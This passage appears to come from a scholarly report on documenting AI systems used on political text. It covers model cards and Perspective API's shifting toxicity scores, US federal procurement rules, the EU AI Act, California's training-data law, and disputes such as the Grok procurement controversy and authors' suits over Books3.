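The experiment in which a Hugging Face employee wrote cards for 42 models was also a test of demand. Liang and colleagues chose models that were among the 5,000 most downloaded and had either no card or one of at most 100 words. The new cards averaged almost 600 words. The researchers compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and did the same for 92 similar models whose documentation they left alone. They estimated the effect as:

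effect = (change in models with new cards) − (change in comparison models)

Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that influences all models, such as a seasonal dip. The employee uploaded the cards in two batches, a week apart, in November 2022.

| Batch | Models given cards | Change in their downloads | Change in comparison models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26 | +2.2% (95% interval −1.5 to 5.9) | +2.4% |
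| Second | 16 | +29.0% (10.6 to 47.5) | No significant change |

The estimated effect for the larger batch is slightly below zero. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect. This is unconvincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November, within three weeks after each upload, and the comparison models were measured over the same holiday. It seems more likely that downloads of a few models in the small batch rose by chance, or that cards increase downloads for some models and not others.

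Even a reliable increase in downloads would not show whether people used the models well. A political leaning classifier might get 100 downloads a week, 60 by researchers studying news and 40 by landlords checking on tenants, and then 129 after its developer adds a card. The total is the same whether the 29 extra downloads all come from researchers, in which case the card has done good, or all from landlords who hadn't understood before what the model could do, in which case it has done harm.

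A good model card should sometimes reduce downloads. A developer who writes that a model fails on tweets presumably wants people analyzing tweets to choose a different model. To judge a card's effect on use, researchers would have to find out what people who downloaded the model did with it and what people who left the page chose instead.

### The card for Perspective API

Perspective API takes a short text and returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Users typically treat text that scores above a threshold of about 0.5 to 0.7 as toxic. At its peak, the service handled 500 million requests a day. Its users have included the *New York Times*, *El País*, Reddit and hundreds of researchers.

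One of the two sample model cards that Mitchell and colleagues presented at a conference in January 2019 described Perspective, a toxicity scorer. The card listed helping human moderators and giving feedback to people writing comments as uses, and it excluded fully automated moderation and judging specific individuals. It defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment likely to make someone leave a discussion.

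The card's entry on training data began with the word "proprietary". It listed Wikipedia and the *New York Times* as example sources of comments and stated that crowdworkers had labelled them. It did not give the number of comments or their dates, or describe the crowdworkers. The test results covered only the template sentences with identity terms, which the card described as a small and specific set. There were no results for real comments, news, politicians' speech or any language other than English.

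A political scientist who read this card in 2019 would have found no warning against using the scores to compare parties and no evidence that they were fit for that purpose.

### What researchers did with the scores

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, surveyed 241 papers that use or study the service. Eighteen were critiques. They sorted the other 223 by use:

| Use | Papers |
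|---|---|
| Testing Perspective, or comparing another classifier with it | 83 |
| Grading the output of LLMs, or finding prompts that provoke them | 61 |
| Measuring toxicity in online discussion | 50 |
| Removing toxic text from the training data of LLMs | 29 |

None of these uses clearly breaches either exclusion in the card, which complicates the usual conclusion that people ignored the documentation.

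The researchers' conclusions often went further than the scores could support. Hartmann and colleagues describe papers that use toxicity scores to study hate speech, political incivility or the safety of LLMs, without mentioning that these differ from toxicity. They cite a study of tweets by members of the US Congress, in which Gervais and others compared the scores with human judgements of political incivility. The F1 score was no higher than 0.33 at any threshold they chose. A classifier has that score if, for example, two thirds of the tweets it flags are civil and it misses two thirds of the uncivil ones.

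The published definition required a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but annotators could apply the label if either was true. A post calling a minister a liar could therefore count as toxic for its rudeness even if it drew hundreds of people into the argument.

The scores are also easy to misread. Jigsaw adjusted them using a test set in which half the comments were toxic, but in most real collections far fewer are. Suppose a score of 0.7 really did mean a 70 percent chance of toxicity in that balanced set, which is odds of 7 to 3. If only one comment in ten is toxic, the starting odds are 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1, and the result becomes:

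(7/3) × (1/9) = 0.26, or a probability of about 21 percent

A researcher who reports every comment scoring above 0.7 as "probably toxic" would be wrong about many of them. A user could have worked this out from Jigsaw's technical documentation, which mentioned the balanced test set. But the published documentation did not mention that the service scored only the first 501 characters of a text. This limit makes no difference for a tweet, but a ten-minute parliamentary speech would have been scored only on its opening remarks.

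### Results that changed when the model did

Jigsaw had to retrain the model from time to time because slurs and coded insults change. But it did not publish a list of changes or let users choose a version. It announced updates in an online group, but warned that it could not announce every one.

Hartmann and colleagues report that when Pozzobon and others used a later version of Perspective to rescore a widely used collection of prompts for testing LLMs, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. This cut the number of toxic prompts by 49 percent. Similar rescoring changed the ranking of 37 models on a well-known benchmark.

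The same error could affect political research. If a team scored a party's 2020 campaign posts in 2020 and its 2022 campaign posts in 2022, a change of that size could make the party look twice as polite. Scoring all the posts on the same day would avoid this, but only a team that knew about the retraining would see the need.

Mitchell and colleagues had shown in their own tests how much two versions of this model differed, and they had recommended a new card with every release. With a dated card for each version, researchers would at least have known which of their scores were comparable.

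### Why German posts scored higher

In Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023), in *Toxic Bias*, the outsiders who found a fault went a long way towards explaining it and then got stuck. —

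## Laws and purchasing rules that require documentation

Developers write most data statements and model cards voluntarily, but governments have begun to require some documentation. US federal agencies request it when they buy LLMs, the European Union requires it from developers who sell there, and California makes developers post a notice about their training data. Each rule covers some of the facts that matter for political text, but none requires anyone to report the politics of the people who labelled the text or rated the model's answers.

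### The federal order and the budget office's memo

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It allows agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two "unbiased AI principles". The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also must not intentionally build partisan judgements into the output unless users ask for them or can readily find out about them.

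That last exception gives documentation a legal role, because vendors can be open about ideological judgements by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or test results. A developer who published an instruction to favour free markets would seem to satisfy this part of the principle, although the model might still fail the requirement to be neutral. The ban also covers only intentional judgements. Nobody meant the Polish emotion model to score opposition politicians higher, so a similar bias in an LLM would not breach it.

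The White House's budget office turned the order into instructions for agencies with memo M-26-04, the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Since 11 December 2025, agencies have had to request four things from anyone offering them an LLM:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model card, system card or data card
- resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides
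- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, for which a general inbox is enough

The second item is weaker than it appears because the memo treats the three kinds of card as alternatives, noting that few vendors produce all of them. A vendor can therefore provide a model card that says almost nothing about the data. The memo mentions what cards often contain, such as a summary of training and some benchmark scores, but sets no required fields. Large developers already publish most of this material, so they can meet the minimum with little extra work.

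Agencies may request more information if the planned use warrants it. For political text, the most relevant addition is the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests. The memo gives the example of testing pairs of prompts on political topics. Agencies can also ask for system prompts, the kinds of output filters block, any changes a reseller made to the model, and the country where any foreign training work took place. They can ask about changes made to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal government, which on a plain reading includes California as well as the EU. The memo discourages agencies from demanding model weights.

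The budget office advises agencies to make the requirements "material" to eligibility and payment, which lets an agency terminate the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under the order, the vendor gets a reasonable period to fix the problem and pays the cost of removing the system if the agency terminates. Making the requirements material may also expose vendors to the False Claims Act, under which a contractor who knowingly makes a false statement that is material to payment can owe three times the government's loss. Inventing a bias result could therefore cost a vendor far more than admitting that nobody ran the test.

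The memo exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. It also exempts AI that contractors use incidentally for their own administration. Agencies need not apply it to LLMs they get under a free open-source licence, but they should still check those models before use. The memo largely leaves other kinds of AI to each agency's judgement, and its guidance on them discusses only generative tools, such as those for images and voice. An agency could therefore buy a stance detector or a toxicity scorer without requesting any of these documents. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office's director extends it.

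### From the memo to the contract

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), issued on 8 May, includes a complete contract clause. Under the clause, an AI system must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" in its default behaviour. Unlike the order, this requirement applies whatever the developer intended, so it covers accidental bias. The clause also covers AI systems in general, so it could apply to a classifier.

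The contractor must document the system's intended uses, limitations and known risks, and the characteristics of its data "where reasonably knowable". It must also supply a "data card", but the department uses that term for an account of data handling, privacy and security, so a vendor could complete one without mentioning any source of training text. Elsewhere the department tells its buyers to ask for a description of data provenance when they invite bids.

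The contractor also has to test for ideological bias, recheck the system every year and provide summaries on request. It must give advance notice of material changes, including any changes to training data sources that it knows of and can disclose. If the contractor breaches the clause, the department can set a deadline for correction. After that, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the contractor's performance evaluation or terminate the contract. The same terms bind subcontractors, but they do not apply to the management contracts under which companies and universities run most of the department's laboratories.

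Neither the memo nor the department's clause sets a threshold for bias. Suppose an agency runs 200 pairs of political prompts and finds 20 in which one answer is clearly better, 12 favouring the left and 8 the right. A model with no leaning would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time, and a split of 16 to 4 or more uneven about 1 percent of the time. With no threshold in the contract, an official could call either result a breach.

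The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies buy from, took longer to settle its terms. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the March 2026 draft asked contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure a system complied with the principles, and the June draft removed that qualification. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the June draft. The software industry group BSA said that implementing the principles was infeasible.

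The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, found that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" had mostly disappeared, along with the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make an LLM prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity when it answers factual questions. The government can still run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and it can suspend use of the model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor dealt with the problem.

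Contractors must report, within seven calendar days, any change that materially increases bias in the output, a guarantee that users of Perspective API did not have. But a contractor can report an increase only if it measured bias before and after the change, so the rule does little unless somebody tests regularly.

GSA's AI contract clause applies where an LLM is a material feature of what the government is buying and handles government data, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Contractors have 72 hours to report a material violation. After termination for cause, the clause caps what a contractor can owe for removing the system at 25 percent of the order, or $500,000 on a $2 million order.

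In a later article, *'Hallelujah'* (2026), Will notes that GSA cut the list of "unbiased AI principles" from the clause, but contractors must still provide, on request, documentation and testing methods tied to those principles. Presumably they have to look up the definition in the order or the memo.

The Pentagon followed with a memo dated 20 October 2026. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes three templates: a form for choosing which documents to request, instructions to bidders on what to submit, and contract terms. Each part of the department must comply with the principles but may adapt the wording to the context and risk of a purchase. Two military offices buying the same LLM could therefore receive different evidence about its political bias.

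### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to private as well as public buyers. It sets separate documentation requirements for general-purpose models, which include LLMs, and for systems whose uses it classes as high-risk.

Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation and give it to the European Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request. The documentation covers the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy, how the provider trained and tested it, and the type, provenance and selection of the data. The provider must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from both requirements, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the law calls systemic risk.

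All providers, including open-source ones, must publish a summary of their training content. In the Commission's template, they list the main public datasets, the languages covered, the latest date of data collection, and whether they trained on synthetic data or data from users. For text collected from the web, they must state when their crawlers ran and list the top 10 percent of domain names by the amount of content taken, though small companies can list fewer.

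The list of domains may be the most useful item for political text. An outsider could compare it with outlet ratings and see which news sites the model learned from, much as Ceron and colleagues did for corpora that still had their web addresses. But the provider doesn't have to publish how much text came from each site, so a list of 40 left-leaning and 40 right-leaning outlets would look balanced even if one side supplied nine tenths of the words. The summary also can't show which articles the provider filtered out.

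These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of models released earlier have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and restrict their sale. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The high-risk rules cover AI systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. A chatbot that a party built to persuade undecided voters would be high-risk. The rules exclude systems whose output voters don't encounter directly, such as software for organising a campaign, so a program that planned canvassers' routes would not be high-risk. A classifier that predicted voters' leanings to help canvassers choose which doors to knock on would probably be excluded too, since voters never see its output,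 though data protection law would still apply.

A system's intended purpose is the one its provider states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents, and it can determine whether the stricter rules apply. The developer of a general chatbot doesn't offer it as a tool for influencing votes, so the election category doesn't cover it, even if thousands of people ask it whom to support. If a campaign turned the chatbot into a persuasion tool, the campaign could take on the provider's duties. A news aggregator's political leaning classifier and a newspaper's toxicity scorer would normally stay outside the category because they aren't meant to influence votes.

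The EU AI Act's documentation requirements for high-risk systems go further than any other rule described here. The technical documentation must describe where the data came from and how it was selected, labelled and cleaned. It must also report accuracy, both overall and for the specific groups of people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. Regulators can inspect this file, and organisations that use the system get instructions covering its purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks. The public sees only a short entry in an EU database. A provider that breaks these rules faces the same maximum fine as one with a general-purpose model, and misleading the authorities can bring a fine of up to 1 percent of turnover or €7.5 million.

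The EU AI Act's documentation duties for systems built to influence elections do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but a new regulation moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. The content of the duties stayed the same. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the change is mostly cosmetic and only gives Brussels more time. The last parts of the law will apply in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline. France's presidential election, due in spring 2027, will take place before the documentation duties start.

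### California's training-data law

California's Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is the only one of these rules written entirely for the public. Anyone who offers Californians a generative AI system, even for free, must post a summary of its training data on their website. The law covers systems released since 2022. Anyone who substantially modifies a system, including by further training, must update the summary.

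The summary has twelve required items. Several would help a reader of political text:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the data serve the system's intended purpose
- the types of labels, if the data have any
- whether the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why
- when the data were collected and first used
- whether the developer used synthetic data

The others include the approximate number of data points, and whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information.

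The law requires only a "high-level" summary. A developer might try to satisfy it with "publicly available web pages, collected from 2019 onwards", which would not show whether those pages included party websites, news or arguments on Reddit. The law sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general law against unfair competition. xAI has challenged the documentation law in court. Systems built only for national security or defence, and available only to federal bodies, are exempt. So are classifiers, since they don't generate content.

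### What the rules leave out

The table compares the rules on questions a reader would ask about political text. The federal column covers only the budget office's memo, since individual agencies can require more.

| Question | US memo M-26-04 | EU, general-purpose models | EU, high-risk systems | California AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the text come from? | Only if the vendor's card covers it | Yes, partly in public | Yes | Yes, in summary |
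| What period does it cover? | No specific request | Collection dates | No specific request | Collection dates |
| How was it labelled? | No specific request | No specific request | Labelling procedures | Types of labels |
| What were the annotators' politics? | No | No | No | No |
| Which uses are ruled out? | Acceptable use policy | Acceptable use policy | Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse | No |
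| How do errors differ by party? | Political bias tests, if the agency asks | No specific request | Accuracy for specific groups | No |
| Who receives the answers? | The agency | Regulators and companies building on the model; the public gets a summary | Regulators and users | The public |

Even the rules that most directly concern annotators do not cover their political views. A federal agency can ask in which country training work took place. The answer might reveal that people in Kenya rated a model's answers about American elections, but it would not describe those people or the instructions they received. A European regulator could reasonably read "labelling procedures" to include how a provider recruited its annotators, but the law doesn't specify this.

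There are arguments against requiring developers to report annotators' politics. Apart from the privacy problem, a government that can ask about annotators' politics might start demanding particular annotators. Their politics also often had little effect on the labels, and developers now use models for some of the labeling. If lawmakers added one requirement, error rates by party would probably be more useful, because they would reveal a bias whatever its source. Reporting the annotators' politics in aggregate would then help explain the bias.

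A requirement to report errors would need precise wording. In the EU rules, "specific groups" means groups of people on whom a provider intends a system to be used, and a provider might report accuracy by age and sex but overlook political party. The rules on general-purpose models require evaluation results but not political evaluations. The federal memo is the only rule here that explicitly mentions tests on political topics, but it leaves the request optional.

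### Useful disclosure, or an official definition of neutrality

The best argument for the federal rules is that they send documents to a contracting officer, who can ask questions, refuse to buy and withhold money. These powers make the agency a forum in Bovens's sense. The number of companies reporting to the Foundation Model Transparency Index is shrinking, which suggests that voluntary disclosure is a poor substitute. An agency that requests the method of a bias test as well as the score can check how many prompts the developer used and what graded the answers.

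The rules should help most with products that resellers and contractors have adapted, since the original developer's card doesn't cover their changes. An agency that uses its power to ask about those changes could learn of a political instruction that the public will never see.

Some critics accept part of this argument. In Will's article on reactions to the GSA clause, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, agrees that LLMs should be evaluated for bias. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, which had joined a letter criticising the principles, calls the final clause "a better balance".

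The public may learn little from the documents, because the federal rules don't require agencies to publish what they collect and freedom of information law exempts confidential business information. The order also gives nobody a right they can enforce against the government, so someone whose benefit claim went badly after an LLM summarised her file couldn't use it to obtain the model's bias tests.

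The objection to the neutrality requirement is that the government decides what neutral means. DEI is the only dogma the order names, and its description of DEI includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". Suppose an analyst asks an LLM why Black workers earn less on average than white workers. One official might consider an answer that describes research on discrimination truthful, and another might consider it ideological. They would also disagree about an answer that left the research out.

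The later documents soften this principle but keep it. The budget office omitted "such as DEI" when it restated the principle, and the Energy Department's wording protects parties and viewpoints on every side. GSA dropped most of the language but can still test for "unsolicited ideological content". McSherry says she doesn't know what that phrase means, and she worries that officials could declare certain content ideological and refuse to work with the vendor. Anex-Ries thinks even "accuracy" and "objectivity" leave room for an administration to pressure companies. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, raises a similar problem with the Pentagon's separate demand for "model objectivity". In the institute's *Tech leader*, he asks what objectivity means when a model assesses an adversary's intentions.

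If an agency can suspend a vendor's product at any time, the vendor has a reason to guess what officials want to hear. If it sells the same model to everyone, its guesses could also change the answers that ordinary users get. Defenders of the order can reply that every buyer sets specifications, and that the order does not regulate the private market and gives vendors some freedom in how they comply. This is a reasonable reply for a tool that summarises security incidents, where political neutrality hardly comes up. It is less convincing for a public chatbot that explains government policy, because the administration is judging the neutrality of answers about itself.

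Most of these objections concern the neutrality standard, and an agency could request every document in the memo without setting one. The EU and California require disclosures about data but not about whether a model is neutral. This gives officials less room to punish a viewpoint, but it also yields little evidence of whether a model treats parties alike. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, told Will that GSA's changes reflect how unworkable the neutrality requirement is, technically and contractually. If agencies keep testing for bias anyway, they could limit the scope for abuse by publishing the prompts, the threshold for failure and the results for each party. A vendor accused of bias, or a voter who thought the test was slanted, could then dispute the finding.

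## Disputes in which documentation served as evidence

People who challenge a language system over politics have mostly cited its output or a missing document. The best example of a published data description supporting a claim comes from lawsuits over pirated books.

| Dispute | Main evidence | Who could act | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocacy groups against federal use of Grok, from 2025 | Outputs reported in the press; no published evaluation | White House budget office | Agencies kept their access |
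| Republican National Committee against Google's spam filter, from 2022 | Outside testing | Election regulator, then a federal court | Both dismissed the case |
| Missouri's attorney general against four AI companies, 2025 | Chatbots' answers to one question | The attorney general, by suing | No suit before he left office |
| British lawmakers against Google, 2025 | A late model card | Google | Google denied any breach |
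| xAI against California, from 2025 | The duty to publish a data summary | Federal courts | xAI lost the first round and appealed |
| Authors against Meta, from 2023 | A published list of training data | Federal court | Meta admitted the use but won on fair use |

### Grok and the neutrality order

On 28 August 2025, five weeks after President Trump signed the neutrality order, more than 30 advocacy groups asked the White House budget office to bar xAI's chatbot Grok from federal work. The evidence in their letter (Public Citizen, 2025) came almost entirely from the press. Grok had promoted claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, questioned the Holocaust's death toll, repeated climate denial and called itself "MechaHitler". The groups argued that Grok was neither truthful nor neutral, and that nobody had published the evaluation that federal rules required.

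They also wrote that no safety information about Grok was publicly available. That seems to have been out of date, because xAI's model card for Grok 4 is dated 20 August. Hickok (2026) writes in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that the card acknowledges political bias but gives no meaningful detail on what xAI did about it. Such an admission from the developer would have been ideal evidence for a complaint about neutrality, yet none of the groups' three letters cites the card. Hickok, whose organisation signed the letters, adds that the card for Grok 4.1 doesn't contain the word "bias".

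xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025. When Grok praised Hitler that July, outsiders could see that the company had recently told it to "not shy away" from politically incorrect claims, and that xAI then removed the line. Critics could identify a likely cause within days, which they could not have done from a model card written at release. But the published prompts also weakened the July outputs as evidence against federal use, since an agency might get Grok with a different prompt.

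GSA responded in September by agreeing to offer Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast to every agency for 42 cents until March 2027. A GSA official quoted in FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation* said that the agency's safety team had tested Grok 3 and Grok 4, tried to reproduce the reported problems and looked for systematic bias. GSA's data office then cleared Grok 4. The article reports no result for Grok 4 Fast. It gives no prompts, scores or pass mark, so readers can't tell whether the test was demanding.

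At a Senate hearing that month, Senator Jacky Rosen confronted Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, with examples of Grok's antisemitism. He replied that they "obviously aren't truth seeking and accurate". He also conceded that they were the kind of behaviour the order was meant to prevent, but he never said that the product offered to agencies broke the rules. Public Citizen's *Urgent Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2025) nonetheless treats his testimony as an official acknowledgement that Grok's outputs violated the order.

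In another exchange, Senator Ed Markey presented a post in which Grok described itself as trained on conservative ideology. Kratsios agreed that a model would violate the order "if the model wasn't truth seeking or accurate". A chatbot's account of its own training is poor evidence because it may be made up. If xAI had published a proper description of the training data, Markey could have checked the post against it.

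The groups asked the budget office to suspend Grok, publish any tests and explain how the deal fitted the rules. According to FedScoop's *Advocacy groups escalate fight over Grok in government after OneGov deal*, neither GSA nor the budget office answered a request for comment, and xAI sent an automatic reply reading "Legacy Media Lies." By the time of Public Citizen's *Third Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2026), Grok had also produced sexualised images of women and children, and the groups wanted a formal investigation. Federal use still grew, and Hickok notes that Grok is on a Pentagon platform with more than three million users.

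Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, asked the defence secretary in March 2026 what testing the Pentagon had done before it reportedly let Grok into classified systems. A single senator can't compel an answer. Public Citizen requested budget office records on Grok's use under freedom of information law, which lets requesters sue. According to its *FOIA Request Seeks OMB Records on Grok AI's Use* (2026), filed on 14 July, the office had not, to the group's knowledge, released any final compliance determination.

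Its timing weakened the complaint legally. The budget office did not issue its instructions on the neutrality order until December 2025, eleven weeks after the Grok deal, and it told agencies to modify existing contracts "to the extent practicable". The order also gives outsiders no right to enforce it, so the groups could not make the budget office act.

### Testing that needed no document

Republicans had a stronger kind of evidence against Gmail. During the 2020 campaign, computer scientists at North Carolina State University opened email accounts and signed up for messages from candidates of both parties. Gmail sent most of the Republican candidates' messages to spam but few of the Democrats', while Outlook and Yahoo sent a somewhat larger share of Democrats' messages to spam than Republicans'. A spam filter is a text classifier, and the researchers could test this one without Google's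 help because anyone can open an account.

The Republican National Committee cited the finding in a complaint to the Federal Election Commission, arguing that Google had in effect made an illegal gift to Democrats. The commission dismissed the complaint in January 2023, accepting that the filter had a commercial purpose. A federal judge dismissed the party's lawsuit that year and an amended version in 2024. The commission and the judge focused mainly on Google's purpose and legal protections, so neither had to decide how accurate the filter was.

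The test could not have settled that question either. If Republican campaigns sent more messages that people didn't want, a filter that was equally accurate for both parties would still have sent more Republican messages to spam. Telling the difference requires knowing which messages the recipients wanted and calculating the false-positive rate for each party. Google could have published those two rates without helping spammers much.

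In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then attorney general of Missouri, wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI after some chatbots put Trump last when asked to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. He included Microsoft even though its chatbot had declined to give a ranking. He suggested that the companies might be deceiving consumers and demanded internal records on how they had shaped the answers. Bailey relied on a single question, which is a very poor test of political bias, especially when it asks for an opinion. Still, an attorney general can investigate and sue, so his letter is harder to ignore than one from an advocacy group. Bailey left for the FBI that September without having sued.

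### A model card that came late

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, although it had promised at a summit in Seoul the year before to be open about its safety testing. A card followed about a month later. In August, Fortune (2025) reported that 60 British lawmakers had signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments. The letter, which the campaign group PauseAI (2025) published, calls the card "minimal" and criticizes it for having no substantive detail on outside testing.

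Google gave two different defences. In early April its head of product for Gemini told a journalist that there was no model card because the release was "experimental", according to PauseAI's timeline. After the letter, a spokesperson told TIME that the company was keeping its promises and that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5.

The lawmakers had complained that Google would not confirm to journalists whether government bodies had been involved in testing. The second defence included that confirmation. The pressure may have prompted it, though the order of events doesn't prove this.

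The lawmakers could not get much further, because they had written to the company itself and the commitments were voluntary. In July, a member of parliament asked the government whether Google had complied. The minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that the institute was in talks with developers (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025). Even a prompt and thorough model card might not have covered politics, since the Seoul commitments were about severe risks.

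### xAI's suit against California

xAI went to court to avoid writing the document. On 29 December 2025, three days before California's training-data law took effect, it sued the state's attorney general. Its datasets are trade secrets that are "valuable precisely because they are not public", the company argued in the complaint quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It made three constitutional claims, which CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) sets out: that the law takes its property, compels it to speak, and is too vague.

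On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win on any of the three claims. The law firm Jones Walker (2026) cautions that he did not rule the law constitutional. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

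Part of the appeal concerns whether anyone would use the summaries. California's attorney general told the court that they contain facts that "will help consumers decide" which model to use, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The argument matters because American courts give states more freedom to require factual statements in commerce than to require other kinds of speech. The Knight Institute argues in its supporting brief, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), that people also need the information as citizens.

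The evidence for the consumer argument is thin, given that almost half of the analysts Crisan and colleagues interviewed couldn't explain what a model did after seeing its documentation. Journalists and researchers are more likely readers, but the summaries may not help them much either. Popular AI notes that an illustrator might learn which dataset to check and when the developer collected it, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works.

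### Books named in a dataset description

Book authors used a description of training data in a lawsuit against Meta. In February 2023 Meta published a paper on its first LLaMA model that listed the training data, including a collection called Books3. "The Pile: An 800GB Dataset of Diverse Text for Language Modeling," an earlier paper on the larger dataset that contained Books3, had already said that the collection came from Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site. The files were also available, so authors could search them for their own books. In July 2023 three authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, sued Meta, and others joined later.

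The claim depended on tracing the data's provenance through two documents and a set of files, much as Bender and Friedman intended with their provenance appendix. If any of these had been missing, the plaintiffs would have had to guess where the data came from. Meta later admitted in court that it had used part of Books3. Discovery then produced information that no public document contained, including internal messages about downloading books from another pirate library.

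The same authors had a harder time describing what OpenAI had done. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 named two collections, "Books1" and "Books2", and gave their sizes but not their contents. The plaintiffs estimated from its size that Books2 held about 294,000 titles, and argued that only pirate libraries offered so many. They also attached ChatGPT's summaries of their books to the complaint. This was enough to start a lawsuit, but they had inferred the source of Books2, whereas the case against Meta began with the company's own statement.

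Proof that a company used a text does not establish that the use was unlawful. In June 2025 the judge ruled that Meta's training was fair use, largely because the authors offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that thirteen authors have since asked him for permission to appeal.

A claim of political bias would be even harder to prove with documentation than a copyright claim. In a copyright case, the copying is the alleged wrong, so a record of it is direct evidence. If a claimant showed that a model's training data contained twice as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones, that would establish only a possible cause of bias. The claimant would still need to test the model's answers.

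### Whether developers then disclosed less

Meta's next paper, on Llama 2, described the training data only as a new mix of publicly available data. It appeared on 18 July 2023, eleven days after the authors sued. A legal motive is plausible, because the complaint had just quoted Meta's earlier list of training data, which gave the company an obvious reason not to publish another. But eleven days is a short time to revise a long technical paper, and Meta may have decided earlier, perhaps because of competitors.

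OpenAI's record fits the lawsuit explanation less well. Its GPT-4 report withheld details of the dataset in March 2023, months before the first authors sued, and gave competition and safety as the reasons. Lawsuits over computer code and images had already begun, so fear of litigation might still have played a part. OpenAI's descriptions have remained vague. Hickok quotes the GPT-5 system card, which refers to "diverse datasets", including public internet data and data from partners and users. That description is too general for anyone to check whether a particular title or a party's leaflets were included.

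The reason for withholding data is on record in two cases. According to Hugging Face's page for Books3, the dataset is no longer accessible because of reported copyright infringement. Removing it protects authors, but it also stops other people from checking what the files contained. xAI told the court that it wants to keep its data secret because secrecy makes the data valuable, a commercial reason that would apply even if nobody had ever sued over a book.

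If copyright suits discourage disclosure, as Wan and colleagues suspect, a disclosure rule that applied to every developer would help, because no company would stand out for disclosing.

### What a misclassified person would need

Suppose a newspaper holds back a reader's comment on an election story because a toxicity scorer rated it above the threshold. The reader, who supports party B, finds the scorer's model card. With luck, the card rules out fully automated moderation and reports a false-positive rate of 15 percent for party B's supporters and 5 percent for party A's. She can quote both to the editor, and a conscientious editor might change the newspaper's practice.

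A model card can't show whether a newspaper used the scorer it describes, which version judged a reader's comment, or whether a person read the comment first. It also can't show whether the scorer misjudged that particular comment; someone has to read the comment to determine that.

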